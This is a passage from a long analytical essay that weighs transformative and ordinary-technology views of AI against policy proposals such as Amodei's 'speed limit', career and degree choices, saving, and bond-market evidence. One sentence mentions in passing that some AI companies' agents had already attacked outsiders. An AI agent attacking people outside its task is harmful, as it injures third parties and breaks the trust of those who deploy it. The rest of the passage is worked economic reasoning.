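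Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's call. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused to slow down and that China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, still signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that the accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. However, it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

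In his second essay, of 30 November, Amodei went further and proposed a law that would require companies to assess risks before training or using advanced models, submit to independent tests, admit embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI may improve itself, and meet safety standards before making models more capable. Anthropic will now wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The law might require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January.

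These waits are short. Suppose a company releases a new model every 180 days and stops all work on the next one during the wait. A 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by 8%, and a 90-day wait by 50%. METR found that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, and the 90-day wait would reduce that to about 1.3 times the earlier pace. The actual effect would be smaller because researchers could keep working with the previous model. A 14-day wait is therefore more useful for testing than for slowing development.

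By Narayanan and Kapoor's criteria, such a law would be less extraordinary than the measures they criticise. Congress would pass it in the normal way. It would burden the companies whose agents had already attacked outsiders, so the harm is partly demonstrated and the companies are directly responsible for it. The restriction on self-improvement is still mostly precautionary, because nobody has yet seen self-improvement run out of control.

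Other critics want much more. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently ban superintelligent AI. Amodei rejects even a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states would overtake the democracies. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi welcomes the proposals but says the companies, to protect their secrets, have not given embedded evaluators the full employee-like access they promised. Both companies kept releasing stronger models. Anthropic put out two in November, the month of its stock market listing, according to the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. The report adds that Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, which may improve the chances of a law.

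### Whether the dispute really left philosophy

Fisher and Severini think no scientific proof can settle the disagreement, and they would object to saying that a philosophical dispute simply became a practical one. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning AI researcher who left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. Hinton said that optimists and pessimists differ largely in temperament, and that he himself is "mildly depressed".

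They are partly right, because better benchmarks cannot show whether the future will resemble the history of electricity. But several beliefs that separate the camps now have consequences people can check, such as whether research speeds up when computing power does not grow, or whether growth in software releases catches up with growth in code. The bookkeeper also has to choose a lease even if the dispute is never settled.

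The story is also wrong about the 1960s, when the argument about automation was already a practical matter. That argument stopped being urgent once unemployment fell, and the present dispute could fade in the same way if AI companies run short of money or the incidents stop.

The size and length of the commitments are new. In its IPO filing, Anthropic warns investors of "catastrophic existential risks to humanity", according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). Lawyers list even unlikely dangers in such documents, so the warning is weak evidence of what the company expects. The contracts described in the filing are better evidence, because they will cost the company money if it is wrong.

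However, they are evidence only of belief, and Fisher and Severini warn that believing a prediction can help make it come true. A company that thinks superintelligence is inevitable has a strong reason to build it before anyone else does, and its rivals then have the same reason to hurry. In their view, if superintelligence does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors thought it was.

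## How each view shapes the choice of a career

A student who starts a long degree, like a company that signs a contract for computing power, pays now for a return that depends on what AI can do years later. Economists treat her training as an investment in human capital and usually assume that the skill will keep its value until she retires. If the transformative view is right, that assumption may not hold.

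### What six years of training are worth

Suppose a 24-year-old can start work now at $60,000 a year or train for six years without pay. After training, she would earn $110,000 a year for 35 years, $50,000 a year more than in the other job. Money is worth less the later it arrives, so the calculation discounts future pay at 3% a year.

If each year's pay arrives at the end of the year, the six years of lost pay come to about $325,000 in today's money, and the 35 years of premium to about $900,000. The training is therefore worth about $575,000, as long as the premium doesn't change.

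Now suppose each year brings a 10% chance that AI wipes out the premium for good, in which case she takes the $60,000 job. The premium has only a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of lasting until she qualifies. Allowing for the risk, the premium she expects in year t is worth

50,000 × 0.9^(t−1) ÷ 1.03^t

in today's money. From year 7 to year 41 these amounts add up to about $170,000. She has still given up $325,000, so the training loses about $155,000. It breaks even at a yearly risk of just under 5.7%.

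At a risk of 5.7% a year, the premium has a 50% chance of disappearing within 12 years, by about 2038. Someone who sees a 50% chance of strong AGI by 2035, the latest of the three median dates that *AI 2027* gave, faces a risk of 7.4% a year and would lose about $78,000 by training. If the date is 2050 instead, the risk falls to 2.8% a year and training would gain them about $200,000. Both estimates assume that the premium ends when strong AGI arrives. If AI spreads slowly, the premium could last years longer, which favours training.

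The result also depends on how AI affects the other job. If the same event would eliminate both jobs, some of the pay she gives up is pay she would have lost anyway, so training costs her less.

| Yearly risk | Value of training if the other job is safe | Value of training if both jobs go together |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $575,000 | $575,000 |
| 2% | $287,000 | $302,000 |
| 5% | $37,000 | $74,000 |
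| 10% | −$155,000 | −$86,000 |

With both jobs at risk, the break-even point rises to about 6.7%. If AI threatened only the untrained job, at 10% a year, and she could not replace it, the training would be worth about $1.5 million. A general fear that AI will take jobs is therefore no reason to avoid training. She needs to know whether the training leads to safer work than she would otherwise do.

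The example leaves out tuition, tax and whether she enjoys the work. It also assumes the premium disappears all at once, although it can shrink while the job survives. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, described what happened to London's taxi drivers in a May 2026 interview with the organisation. They once had to memorise the city's whole road map. Then Uber made it easy for anybody with a car to do similar work, and by Todd's rough figures the number of drivers tripled while their pay fell by about 20%. Drivers who had spent years learning the streets still had work, but they had lost part of the return on that effort.

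### Advice from people who expect rapid change

80,000 Hours, named for the number of hours in a working life, advises people who want to do good with their careers. In 2025 it narrowed its focus to AI because it had come to think that most of the best opportunities lay in helping the arrival of AGI go well.

Todd plans around three scenarios. In one, the AI companies are right, an automated AI researcher arrives within a couple of years, and AGI follows between 2028 and 2030. In another, bottlenecks delay the automated researcher until the early 2030s. In the slowest, current methods reach their limits and progress stalls, perhaps for decades.

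Todd advises most young people to plan for the middle scenario. Some people who share his concerns argue that everyone should act as if the earliest dates were right, since the world would then be least prepared and each person's help would matter most. But Todd thinks someone who spends ten years rising in government may be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. A tenfold increase over ten years is 26% a year. If each year also carries a 10% chance that the important decisions will be over, waiting one more year multiplies the graduate's expected influence by 1.26 × 0.9, or 1.13, so she should keep building her skills. A senior official whose influence grows only 5% a year gets 1.05 × 0.9, or 0.95, and should act now.

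That reasoning concerns doing good. For people who mainly want to stay employed, 80,000 Hours' *How not to lose your job to AI* (2025) lists four features of skills that should gain value:

- AI finds them hard;
- they help people put AI to use;
- they produce things that society could use far more of;
- other people find them hard to learn.

A waiter in an expensive restaurant meets the first condition but not the last, since many people could switch to waiting tables if they lost other work. Electricians who work on data centres in Virginia meet both, and Todd says their pay has already risen sharply. He still advises against giving up a future in consulting to become a plumber, because office jobs pay so much more that their wages could fall and plumbers' wages rise for years before the two met. He suggests looking for office work that is messier or involves managing and dealing with people.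 The article also recommends small or growing organisations, side projects and larger savings.

It is harder to judge when to leave a field. Todd describes an economic model from Epoch AI in which AI goes from doing 10% of tasks in 2026 to doing all of them in the early 2030s. Human wages rise tenfold, keep rising for several years after full automation becomes possible, and then crash. If AI never gets past 99% of tasks, wages in the model rise indefinitely, because everyone works on the tasks that remain. Someone who leaves a field as soon as AI becomes good at it could therefore miss its best-paid years. But a worker in 2026 cannot tell from the model whether AI will learn to do the last 1% of tasks, and so which path wages will follow.

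Many people with the transformative view want to work on AI safety. Todd, who wrote the April 2025 post "Should you quit your job – and work on risks from AI?", thinks a move into the field can take as little as three months. It involves reading about the field, talking to people at organisations that might be hiring, applying for jobs and fellowships, and producing a piece of work to show employers. The organisations need lawyers, managers, accountants and writers as well as researchers.

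Todd's example of someone who made the move is Jess Whittlestone, who studied philosophy at Oxford, worked on evidence-based policy and went on to lead the AI policy team at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. In August 2025 Forbes reported on students who had left university over AI, including one from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety and one from Harvard who joined Redwood Research. These cases show that the move is possible, but not how often it works out, because people who applied and got nowhere rarely appear in interviews. Todd says many of these jobs attract a lot of applicants for each place.

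Others believe the forecasts but have not changed their plans. *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days of the Anthropocene* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2025) describes a graduate student who expected AGI in about three years. Later in the same conversation, he said he planned to spend two more years on his doctorate, then take a research post, then look for a university job. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the student was planning his life around a different belief from the one he expressed over beers.

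The student may have been more consistent than that. If three years was his best guess, he could still have thought it quite likely that AGI would take ten. Finishing a doctorate also takes little more time for someone who has already done most of it.

Sohl-Dickstein advises those who stay in research to choose short, focused projects in large teams, because a scientist who works for two years on a problem may find that a new model could have solved it in three days. He calls the loss of open-ended exploration "horrifying" but probably unavoidable. He also wants researchers to make themselves use AI tools, however awkward they are.

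He also argues for ambition. If AI threatens every career, he says, people who choose a safe one give up reward without gaining much safety. But a shared risk alone doesn't support that conclusion. Suppose a safe job has a 90% chance of working out and an ambitious one 45%, and AI has a 50% chance of ending both. The chances fall to 45% and 22.5%, so the safe job is still twice as likely to succeed. His argument is stronger against careers whose rewards come late, such as a professorship after ten years on a modest salary, because they lose the most if time is short.

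### Whether to start a long degree

People who expect rapid change disagree most about long degrees. Jad Tarifi, a former Google executive who founded an AI company, is at one extreme. He thinks such degrees take so long that AI will have caught up by graduation (Fore, 2025, *Ex–Google exec says degrees in law and medicine are a waste of time*).

The forum post *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* argues more narrowly that a doctorate, which takes three to seven years depending on the country, is a long commitment if AGI may come soon. It adds that employers in machine learning and AI safety care more about good work than about degrees, so people who want a doctorate mainly for the credential could start work immediately. In *How not to lose your job to AI*, Todd advises caution about starting long training, such as a doctorate or medicine. But his advice to plan for the middle scenario gives young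 people some reason to spend years on training.

There is also a case for paying less attention to the dates, because forecasts of AGI are so uncertain that a student's fit for a career can matter more than whether the median date is 2032 or 2036. For example, a student who would be an excellent researcher but a poor manager should not go into management just because a forecast moved by four years.

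Many doctoral students are paid something and do research from early on, so those who stop halfway still leave with research experience, whereas a medical student who stops halfway cannot practise. The legal requirement for a medical licence, however, could protect doctors' pay for years after AI matches their judgment. Tarifi's argument is about when AI will catch up with doctors, but the return on a medical degree also depends on when hospitals and legislators let AI take over doctors' work.

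Todd also doubts that anyone needs to find work that will be safe from automation in 40 years. He argues that the choice won't have mattered if AI leads to catastrophe. Otherwise, he expects society to be 100 or 1,000 times richer, and thinks most people would be better off even if inequality grew. The argument depends on some of that wealth reaching people who own little. It also doesn't cover the years before that wealth arrives, when graduates may have debts to repay.

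### Advice from the ordinary-technology side

Narayanan addressed the same worry in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), his July keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. He said that if AI will replace everything people do within a few years, the right response may be to build wealth as fast as possible before skills lose their value, and many people in Silicon Valley have chosen that path. He believes AI will instead amplify what people can do. If he is right, this is the best time there has ever been to build skills, and people who spend it chasing money will have wasted that opportunity.

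The opposite mistake is also expensive. A programmer who turns down an extra $100,000 a year for five years to learn more gives up $500,000 before tax, and if AI then replaces her skills, she has neither the money nor the job. Narayanan's argument is persuasive to someone who already thinks replacement is unlikely, but much less so to someone who thinks it as likely as not.

Narayanan's case for skills rests on what has happened to programmers. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (June 2026), he and Kapoor divide the job into three layers: deciding what to build, writing and fixing the code, and delivering the result, which includes testing it, maintaining it and taking responsibility for it. AI has reduced the work in the middle layer. In an interview with Mounk, Narayanan put each layer at about a third of the work. If AI eliminated the middle third and the rest took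 as long as before, an engineer could produce 50% more, which is useful but far from the tenfold gain that would let a firm dismiss nine engineers out of ten.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect better models to remove the other two layers. Once AI can make a decision, every competitor can use it for that decision, so the advantage moves to harder decisions that people still make. They also think societies can choose to keep people accountable for important software through law and professional norms.

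Mounk objected that AI might learn to judge which problems are worth solving within three, five or ten years, and that new companies could organise themselves around it from the start. The decision to become an engineer depends mainly on whether this happens. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about accountability is partly a hope about politics, and a student who relies on it is betting that legislators and customers will insist on a human even when that is slow and expensive.

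The two authors also expect demand for software engineers to hold up or grow, because people will want much more software if it is cheaper. But they think individual careers may still be rocky, depending on an engineer's employer, location, seniority and speed of adapting. Programming shows how this can happen. Over 20 years ago, American statisticians began to count programmers, who mainly write code to other people's specifications, separately from software engineers. The number of programming jobs has been falling since well before language models, and they pay much less than software engineering jobs.

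Narayanan predicts the same split in other fields. Machines do best where a computer can check the answer, so he expects people's work to move from building things to evaluating them and deciding what to build. A lawyer would write fewer briefs and spend more time evaluating briefs written by AI. That requires deep knowledge of the law, so he advises people to keep their expertise and add AI tools to it.

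He follows two rules himself. He avoids handing a task to an AI agent and accepting whatever comes back, because people who do this gradually lose control of their work. He also tries to master a task before using AI for it, because people who skip that step lose the little skill they had and come to depend on AI. He spends about 10 hours a week learning new subjects and trying new ways of working. That is a quarter of a 40-hour week, which a professor can arrange far more easily than a junior employee who has to account for every hour.

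The two camps give similar advice on this point. Todd and Sohl-Dickstein also tell people to learn to use AI tools, and Todd's list of valuable skills includes leadership, communication and judgment. They disagree with Narayanan about how long any skill will keep its value, and therefore about how many years to spend learning one.

### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton made a career forecast in 2016 that is now old enough to check. He told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

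An American doctor who chose radiology that summer faced about five years of further training, so she would have qualified just as Hinton's first deadline passed. If she had believed him, she would have chosen another specialty. If that specialty paid $150,000 a year less, switching would have cost her $750,000 before tax from 2022 through 2026.

Radiologists are still in demand. In a 2025 article for Works in Progress, Deena Mousa reported that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology posts that year, and that average pay reached $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Prices rose a little over a third in the same period, so the real increase was closer to 10%. Todd and Narayanan both say that employment has grown, and Narayanan adds that radiologists have adopted AI enthusiastically.

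Todd explains that radiologists spend only about a third of their time analysing images. They also talk to patients, work with other hospital staff and decide whether to trust a scan. If AI halved the time they spend on images, they could handle 20% more cases. Doctors also order more scans when scans are cheaper and faster, which can use up the time saved.

Hinton was therefore wrong about jobs mainly because he drew a conclusion about a whole occupation from a prediction about one task. In 2025 he told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. But his 2016 advice was about training radiologists, and a student could not have known that he meant something narrower.

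The case is good evidence against choosing a career based on one demonstration of what AI can do. It is weaker evidence about the future, because the systems of 2016 could learn to read scans but could not explain the result to a patient or write to the surgeon, and today's systems can do some of both.

The history of bank tellers shows that job growth after automation can give false reassurance for decades. Narayanan mentions that cash machines led banks to open more branches, which increased the number of tellers. Todd adds that each branch needed about half as many tellers, which made branches cheap enough to multiply, and total employment rose for another 20 years. Employment then fell sharply as customers began to bank on their phones and stopped visiting branches. Someone who became a teller at the start of that period had 20 good years, but someone who joined at the end because employment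 had been growing did not. A student who enters radiology in 2026 and qualifies in the early 2030s can't tell from ten years of growth whether she is joining early or late in a similar period.

### What has happened to young workers

In the best-known study of AI and employment, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to examine people at the start of their careers. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then compared the employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations with that in less exposed ones, controlling for anything that affected a whole firm at once. In the November 2025 version, as Tawil reports, employment in the most exposed group had fallen 16% relative to the less exposed group since ChatGPT came out. Older workers showed no such decline. The August 2026 update reported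 a gap of 19% but no widespread displacement.

A relative fall of 19% does not mean that 19% of the exposed jobs have disappeared. If employment in the exposed jobs fell from 100 to 90 while employment in other jobs rose from 100 to 111, the relative fall would be 19%, even though only 10% of the exposed jobs had disappeared.

The cause is also disputed. Lambert and Schindler point to remote work. Many of the jobs that AI can do, such as programming and customer support, are also easy to do from home. Beginners learn a lot from sitting near experienced colleagues, so a firm whose staff work from home has a reason to hire fewer beginners, with or without AI. Comparing workers within one firm does not remove the problem, because the same occupations can be both exposed to AI and easy to do from home. A better test would look at jobs that are exposed to AI but have to be done in an office. If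 young people lost ground there as well, remote work could not be the main explanation.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite a second estimate, for software engineers, from a study by Federal Reserve economists, who calculated how fast the number of engineers would have grown without AI. The actual number was still rising, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly. After three years, this leaves roughly 8 or 9% fewer jobs than there would have been. The method doesn't count people who work for themselves, so it may overstate the loss if AI has helped engineers to start businesses.

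Layoff announcements are much less reliable. Block, the company behind Cash App, cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, and its founder credited AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Block's staff had more than tripled during the pandemic and that the company was under heavy financial pressure. In a survey they cite, 59% of American hiring managers admitted to emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounds better than a shortage of money.

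New York State now asks companies that report mass layoffs to tick a box if AI was a reason. By late May 2026 only Nespresso had ticked it, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as evidence that AI has eliminated few jobs. But firms may be reluctant to blame AI on an official form, and they are keen to credit it when talking to investors, so neither source gives a trustworthy count of jobs lost to AI.

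They also cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives, in which 21% had made large job cuts in anticipation of AI and only 2% because of AI they were already using. They read this as a sign that executives have believed the hype. Even if an employer is wrong about AI, its cuts hurt someone looking for a first job just as much, at least until it recognizes the mistake and starts hiring again.

Most of the adjustment probably happens without announcement. Firms that dismiss experienced staff have to pay severance and lose people who know how the business works. They can instead stop replacing those who leave. If a tenth of the staff leaves each year, a firm that hires nobody shrinks by 27% in three years. That is bad for 22-year-olds and hardly noticeable to people who already work there, which is the pattern in the payroll data.

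Todd warns against taking comfort from small effects. If AI can do 0.5% of a job this year and its share grows eightfold a year, it can do 4% next year, 32% the year after, and the whole job a year later. Employment figures would barely change until shortly before that point. The weak step in this argument is the eightfold growth rate, which Todd takes from the fastest estimates for test tasks. The records from companies suggest that AI improves more slowly at real work. Even so, both views predict steady employment figures for 2026, so those figures can't be used to decide between them.

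The figures give a rough estimate of the present risk. A pessimistic assumption is that 19 out of every 100 people who finish the six-year training never find a job that uses it. Even then, the training would be worth about $404,000 on average if the others kept their premium for life. The losses so far are too small to make long training a bad investment, so the case against it has to rest on a forecast of much larger ones.

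### Choices that do tolerably under both views

A student who can't decide between the views may prefer an option that avoids ruin under either, even though it is never the best. In the invented example, she could instead take a two-year course that gives half the premium, $25,000 a year, for the remaining 39 years of her working life.

| Option | Value with no risk | Value with a 10% yearly risk |
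|---|---|---|
| Six years of training | $575,000 | −$155,000 |
| Six years, but she stops if the premium disappears | $575,000 | −$86,000 |
| Two years for half the premium | $423,000 | $31,000 |

The short course makes money in both columns. Choosing it costs her $152,000 if the skill is safe and saves her $187,000 if the risk is 10%. By the break-even formula, it is the better choice if she gives the 10% case more than a 45% chance. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that she can get half the premium in a third of the time. A short course that leads only to routine office work may bring a smaller premium and a higher risk.

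Training in stages lets her stop if the outlook worsens. In the example, the freedom to leave is worth $69,000 at a 10% risk, provided she can tell when the premium has gone, though she usually won't know right away. Stages that end in a recognised qualification are worth more, because she leaves with something. But staging is worthwhile only if it adds very little cost. If splitting the programme adds a seventh year, it costs her about $89,000 in the safe case and saves only about $21,000 in the risky one.

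Earning while training helps more than either. If an employer paid her $30,000 a year for all six years, she would lose half as much pay, and the training would still roughly break even at a 10% risk. Employers who pay for training usually want something in return, such as a promise to stay for several years, which could become a burden if the field changes.

The choice of field matters as much as the length of training. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) averaged five models of which jobs AI could automate and compared the results with pay. Jobs in healthcare practice offered the best combination of high pay and low exposure to automation. These jobs require knowledge, physical work and contact with patients, so they are a good choice under the ordinary-technology view and should also be among the later ones to be automated under the transformative view.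 Todd suggests that nurses with AI may take over some work that now needs a doctor, which would favour nursing, since it takes less time to train for. But care work is hard, often involves nights, and does not suit everyone who can pass the exams.

Skills that carry over from one industry to another, such as managing people, selling, or checking other people's work, protect against the loss of any one job, but they usually pay less than a specialism does while it lasts. Suppose a broad six-year degree brought a premium of $40,000 instead of the specialised degree's $50,000, but halved the yearly risk from 10% to 5%. The broad degree would lose about $35,000, compared with $155,000 for the specialised one. If there turned out to be no risk, a graduate who chose it would have given up $180,000 for the protection.

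Older workers have less at stake. A 50-year-old who took the two-year course on the same terms and retired at 65 would gain about $136,000 with no risk and about $7,000 at a 10% risk. The $7,000 is not far below the young student's $31,000 because, at that level of risk, most of the expected return comes in the first 15 years at any age.

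## How each view shapes saving and investment

Someone who loses her career to AI still has her savings, and if she owns shares in companies that profit from AI, she also gains from the change that cost her the job. How much to save and what to invest in therefore depend on the same disputed forecasts as the choice of a career, though changing investments is much easier than changing professions.

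### Save less or save more

Supporters of the transformative view disagree about how much to save. Some would save less, because money may stop being useful or their lives may be cut short. Others would save more, because income from capital may replace wages.

Elon Musk is the best-known advocate of saving less. On a podcast in January 2026, he told people not to worry about "squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years" (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*). He expects AI and robots to make goods and medical care so plentiful that people can have whatever they want without savings. He repeated that money will one day not matter in the run-up to SpaceX's stock market listing in June, which made him the world's first trillionaire (Rogelberg 2026).

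Following this advice is expensive if Musk is wrong. Suppose a 35-year-old plans to save $10,000 a year for 30 years and earns 4% a year after inflation. She will retire with about $561,000. If she spends the money for the first ten years and starts saving only once his prediction has failed, she will retire with about $298,000. If she saves and he turns out to be right, she will have given up $10,000 of spending a year for ten years, just before a time when she can have anything. Saving unnecessarily is a much smaller mistake than starting too late, so she would have to be very confident in Musk's forecast to follow his advice. In *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, Schrager (2026) also rejects the advice, although she is an AI optimist and has bet on American growth through an index fund.

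The risk of catastrophe is a better reason to save less. If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone each year, the 35-year-old has a 74% chance of not being killed by it before she is 65. At 5% a year, the chance is only 21%, and money for retirement is worth much less to her. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish collected evidence that people plan this way. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, Malawians saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

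The case for saving more starts with how the economy divides its income. Workers receive about 60% as wages, and the owners of machines, land and companies receive the rest, according to *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a conversation with Alex Imas and Philip Trammell. If output doubled while the wage share fell to 20%, total wages would fall by a third and income from capital would quadruple.

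The blogger L Rudolf L argues in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* that owners of capital would gain power as well as income. Today a rich company often can't buy the best people, because they are rare, hard to recognise and attached to their own projects. After AGI, anyone with enough computing power could run copies of the best AI. Money would buy results more easily than ever, and people without it could no longer rise by working.

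Trammell and Patel, an economist and a podcaster, take the argument much further in their late 2025 essay "Capital in the 22nd Century". They start from Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns, until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts this. They think full automation would probably make inequality grow without end, to the benefit of the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors.

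In replies to L Rudolf L's essay, some commenters question whether any of this gives an ordinary person a reason to save. One says that saving would mean living in a cheap apartment now to own a whole planet later instead of half of one, and can't think of much to do with the second half. Others say that if people keep control of AI, there will be so much wealth that a tiny amount of savings will keep anyone comfortable. But someone who could buy a longer life with the extra money would still want it. L Rudolf L says he was worried about a society in which institutions no longer need people, not about whether individuals should save.

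Extra saving pays off most if AI destroys wages, property rights survive, and neither governments nor rich donors support everyone else. That combination is less likely than transformation as a whole, so a strong belief in the transformative view isn't enough to conclude that a household should save more.

If AI is an ordinary technology, the standard advice still applies. People earn for about 40 years and may live for 20 or 30 more after they retire, so they save while they work and spread the money across shares in many companies and some bonds.

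### How beliefs should reach interest rates

Investors put money behind their beliefs, so market prices might reveal which view they hold. Share prices are hard to interpret because an AI boom could raise a company's profits or let a rival destroy it. Many economists look instead at the real interest rate on government bonds. A standard formula for it is

r = ρ + γ × g + δ

where r is the real interest rate and ρ (rho) is impatience, the extra return people want just for waiting. The growth rate of consumption is g, and γ (gamma) is risk aversion, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to someone as she gets richer. The last term, δ (delta), is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that nobody survives.

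People who expect to be much richer in 2040 have little reason to go without now, so borrowers have to offer them more. People who may not be alive in 2040 also need a higher rate before they will lend. Both the hopeful and the fearful version of the transformative view should therefore push rates up. With impatience at 1%, the formula gives these rates:

| Expected growth | Yearly chance of catastrophe | Real rate if γ = 1 | Real rate if γ = 2 |
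|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | none | 3% | 5% |
| 10% | none | 11% | 21% |
| 10% | 1% | 12% | 22% |

At 30% growth, the usual threshold for explosive growth, the real interest rate would be 31% even with γ at 1. Real rates in the data that Chow and colleagues used had never gone above 5%.

The formula treats growth as certain. In a later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the three economists show that uncertainty lowers the rate by ½γ² times the variance of growth, because people save more when they might end up poor. Suppose γ is 2 and investors expect 10% growth, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Uncertainty then lowers the rate by 18 points, to 3%, which is less than it would be if growth were certain to be 2%. A low rate could therefore mean that investors expect little from AI, or that they expect a lot but don't know who will benefit.

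Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not really one thing. The 2023 paper accepts a version of this point. If AI creates new goods that people badly want, such as a cure for ageing, an extra dollar stays valuable however rich they get, and they have no reason to save less. Fast growth would then not raise interest rates, though a risk of extinction still would.

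### What long-term rates imply

When Chow and his co-authors first made their case, the 30-year real rate in the United States had ended 2022 at 1.6%, after averaging 0.7% over the year. In autumn 2021, Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4%. They argued that either transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or investors are badly wrong. If investors are wrong, anyone could profit by betting that rates will rise, and they estimated that around $1 trillion was available in the US government bond market alone. The sceptical paper *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) used the same kind of evidence.

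Low rates show that investors were not confident of fast growth. They are much weaker evidence about whether investors gave it a 20% chance, because a long-term bond is worth most if growth is slow. With γ at 1, a bond that pays $100 in 30 years is worth about $41 today if growth will be 2% and about $4 if growth will be 10%. An investor who gives fast growth a 20% chance would pay about $34, the average of the two prices weighted by their probabilities.

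| Chance of 10% growth for 30 years | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 3.2% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 11.0% |

Going from no chance to a one-in-five chance raises the interest rate by only 0.7 percentage points, which is easy to miss among everything else that moves rates. Chow and colleagues have a stronger case when they say that investors reject timelines of ten years or less, because a confident belief in those would have an unmistakable effect on rates.

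The 30-year real rate has risen since then, to about 2.5% by late 2025. If the whole rise came from a new fear or hope that savings would be useless in 30 years, because everyone would be dead or have everything they wanted, investors would have to give that future about a 23% chance. This is an upper bound, because other causes probably explain much of the rise. Governments have borrowed heavily, and central banks have stopped buying bonds on the scale they did during the pandemic. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) describe disagreements among US Federal Reserve officials over how AI and fiscal policy affect rates. One official argued that tariffs were pushing the underlying rate down strongly.

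Investors may also be slow to react. In March 2026, Basil Halperin, one of the three economists, was still discussing why interest rates did not reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). Many large holders of government bonds, such as pension funds and foreign central banks, buy them for legal or political reasons and have no view on AI. Someone who bet at the end of 2022 that long-term real rates would rise has probably made money, but this is poor evidence about AI because heavy government borrowing would also have raised rates.

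### What bonds did when new models came out

A more direct test is to look at bond prices when investors learn something about AI. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi first ran such a test in 2025. The July 2026 version of their paper, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If good news about AI makes investors expect faster growth, yields (the rates bonds pay at their current prices) should rise on those dates.

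Yields fell instead. The average decline was more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and lasted about six weeks after the release. A fall of 0.1 points raises the price of a 30-year bond with a single final payment by about 3%, a large move for one piece of news.

To check whether their results were due to chance, the two economists compared them with the results for 5,000 sets of randomly chosen dates. They also sorted the releases by whether Metaculus's median forecast date for general AI moved closer (17 releases) or further away (13 releases) around the time of the release. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 releases that seemed to be good news about the pace of progress.

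The result is weaker than it first looks. Sixteen of the 30 release dates fall in 2025, and the study's main window runs from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after it. The windows add up to more than twice the number of days in the whole study period, so most days count towards several releases. Andrews and Farboodi use a regression to separate the releases' effects, but it works fully only if bonds respond to every release in the same way. After they corrected for testing many bonds at once, the result was statistically significant in the 15-day window but not in the 30-day one.

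If the pattern is real, the simplest model implies that a typical release either lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. It would be odd for good news about AI to have either effect, and economists have offered several other explanations.

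- Gains go to a minority. Caleb Maresca's model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), has growth rising from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero.
- Government debt looks safer. Faster growth would bring in more tax, so investors accept a lower yield. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, develop this idea with Hanno Lustig.
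- People save as a precaution. PIMCO's *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates* gives this reason alongside better public finances. PIMCO manages bond funds, so it has an interest in good news for bonds.

Maresca (2025) had earlier reached the opposite result. In that model, households save heavily before transformative AI arrives, because ownership of it will depend on wealth, yet interest rates still rise. Blockworks quotes a remark that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". If the same economist can derive either a very high rate or one near zero from reasonable assumptions, the level of the rate can't show which view investors hold.

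*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), a follow-up by Björkegren, found that the type of release matters. It repeated the exercise with models that anyone can download, and yields rose around their releases. This may be because people expect gains from open models to spread more widely, which would fit Maresca's explanation. So far, the studies support only the conclusion that bond investors treat AI as news about the whole economy. They don't show whether those investors expect to be richer.

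### Right about the technology, wrong about the shares

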